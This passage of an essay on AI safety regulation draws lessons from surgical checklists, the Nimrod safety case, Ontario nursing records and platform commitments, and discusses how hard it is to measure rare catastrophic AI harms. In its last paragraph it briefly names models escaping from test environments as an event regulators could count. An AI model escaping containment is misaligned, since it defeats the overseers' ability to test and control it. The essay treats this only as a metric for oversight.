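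Four cases can't prove a general rule, especially as three are famous partly because they went wrong. But they do suggest some conditions for improving safety, and the most important is probably that the people who carry out a check can act on the result. A surgeon who learns during the checklist that a patient hasn't had antibiotics can wait and give them. The Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, described an aircraft already in service that almost everyone involved assumed was safe.

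"No" also has to be an acceptable answer on a checklist. Nurses in Ontario got into trouble for leaving a box empty, so they filled in every box. At an AI company, a team would need to be able to report an inconclusive test without having to defend itself to the manager responsible for the launch.

Somebody independent also has to examine the product or practice itself, at least some of the time. Watching operations, opening an implant and reporting an illegal post each test something that a compliance record only describes. These checks have to be required or routine, because TÜV Rheinland did not use its powers, and they protected nobody. If companies can drop a commitment as soon as somebody starts to check it, as the platforms did, good checks may only reduce the number of commitments.

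The effect of a safety code is harder to measure in AI than in surgery because AI's worst harms are rare and leave almost no outcome data. Haynes and colleagues could detect an improvement with fewer than 8,000 patients because 11% of patients had complications before the checklist was introduced. If a good code halved the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through a decade without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. A regulator would therefore learn very little about whether the code worked from ten years without a catastrophe. To detect the difference with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need about 2,300 years of observation with the code and as many without it.

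Regulators will therefore have to count less serious events that happen more often. They could count how often outsiders find a dangerous ability that a provider's own assessment missed, or how often a model escapes from a test environment. Ontario's experience is a warning about both measures, because if companies do the counting and look bad when the number is high, the number may fall because they under-report.
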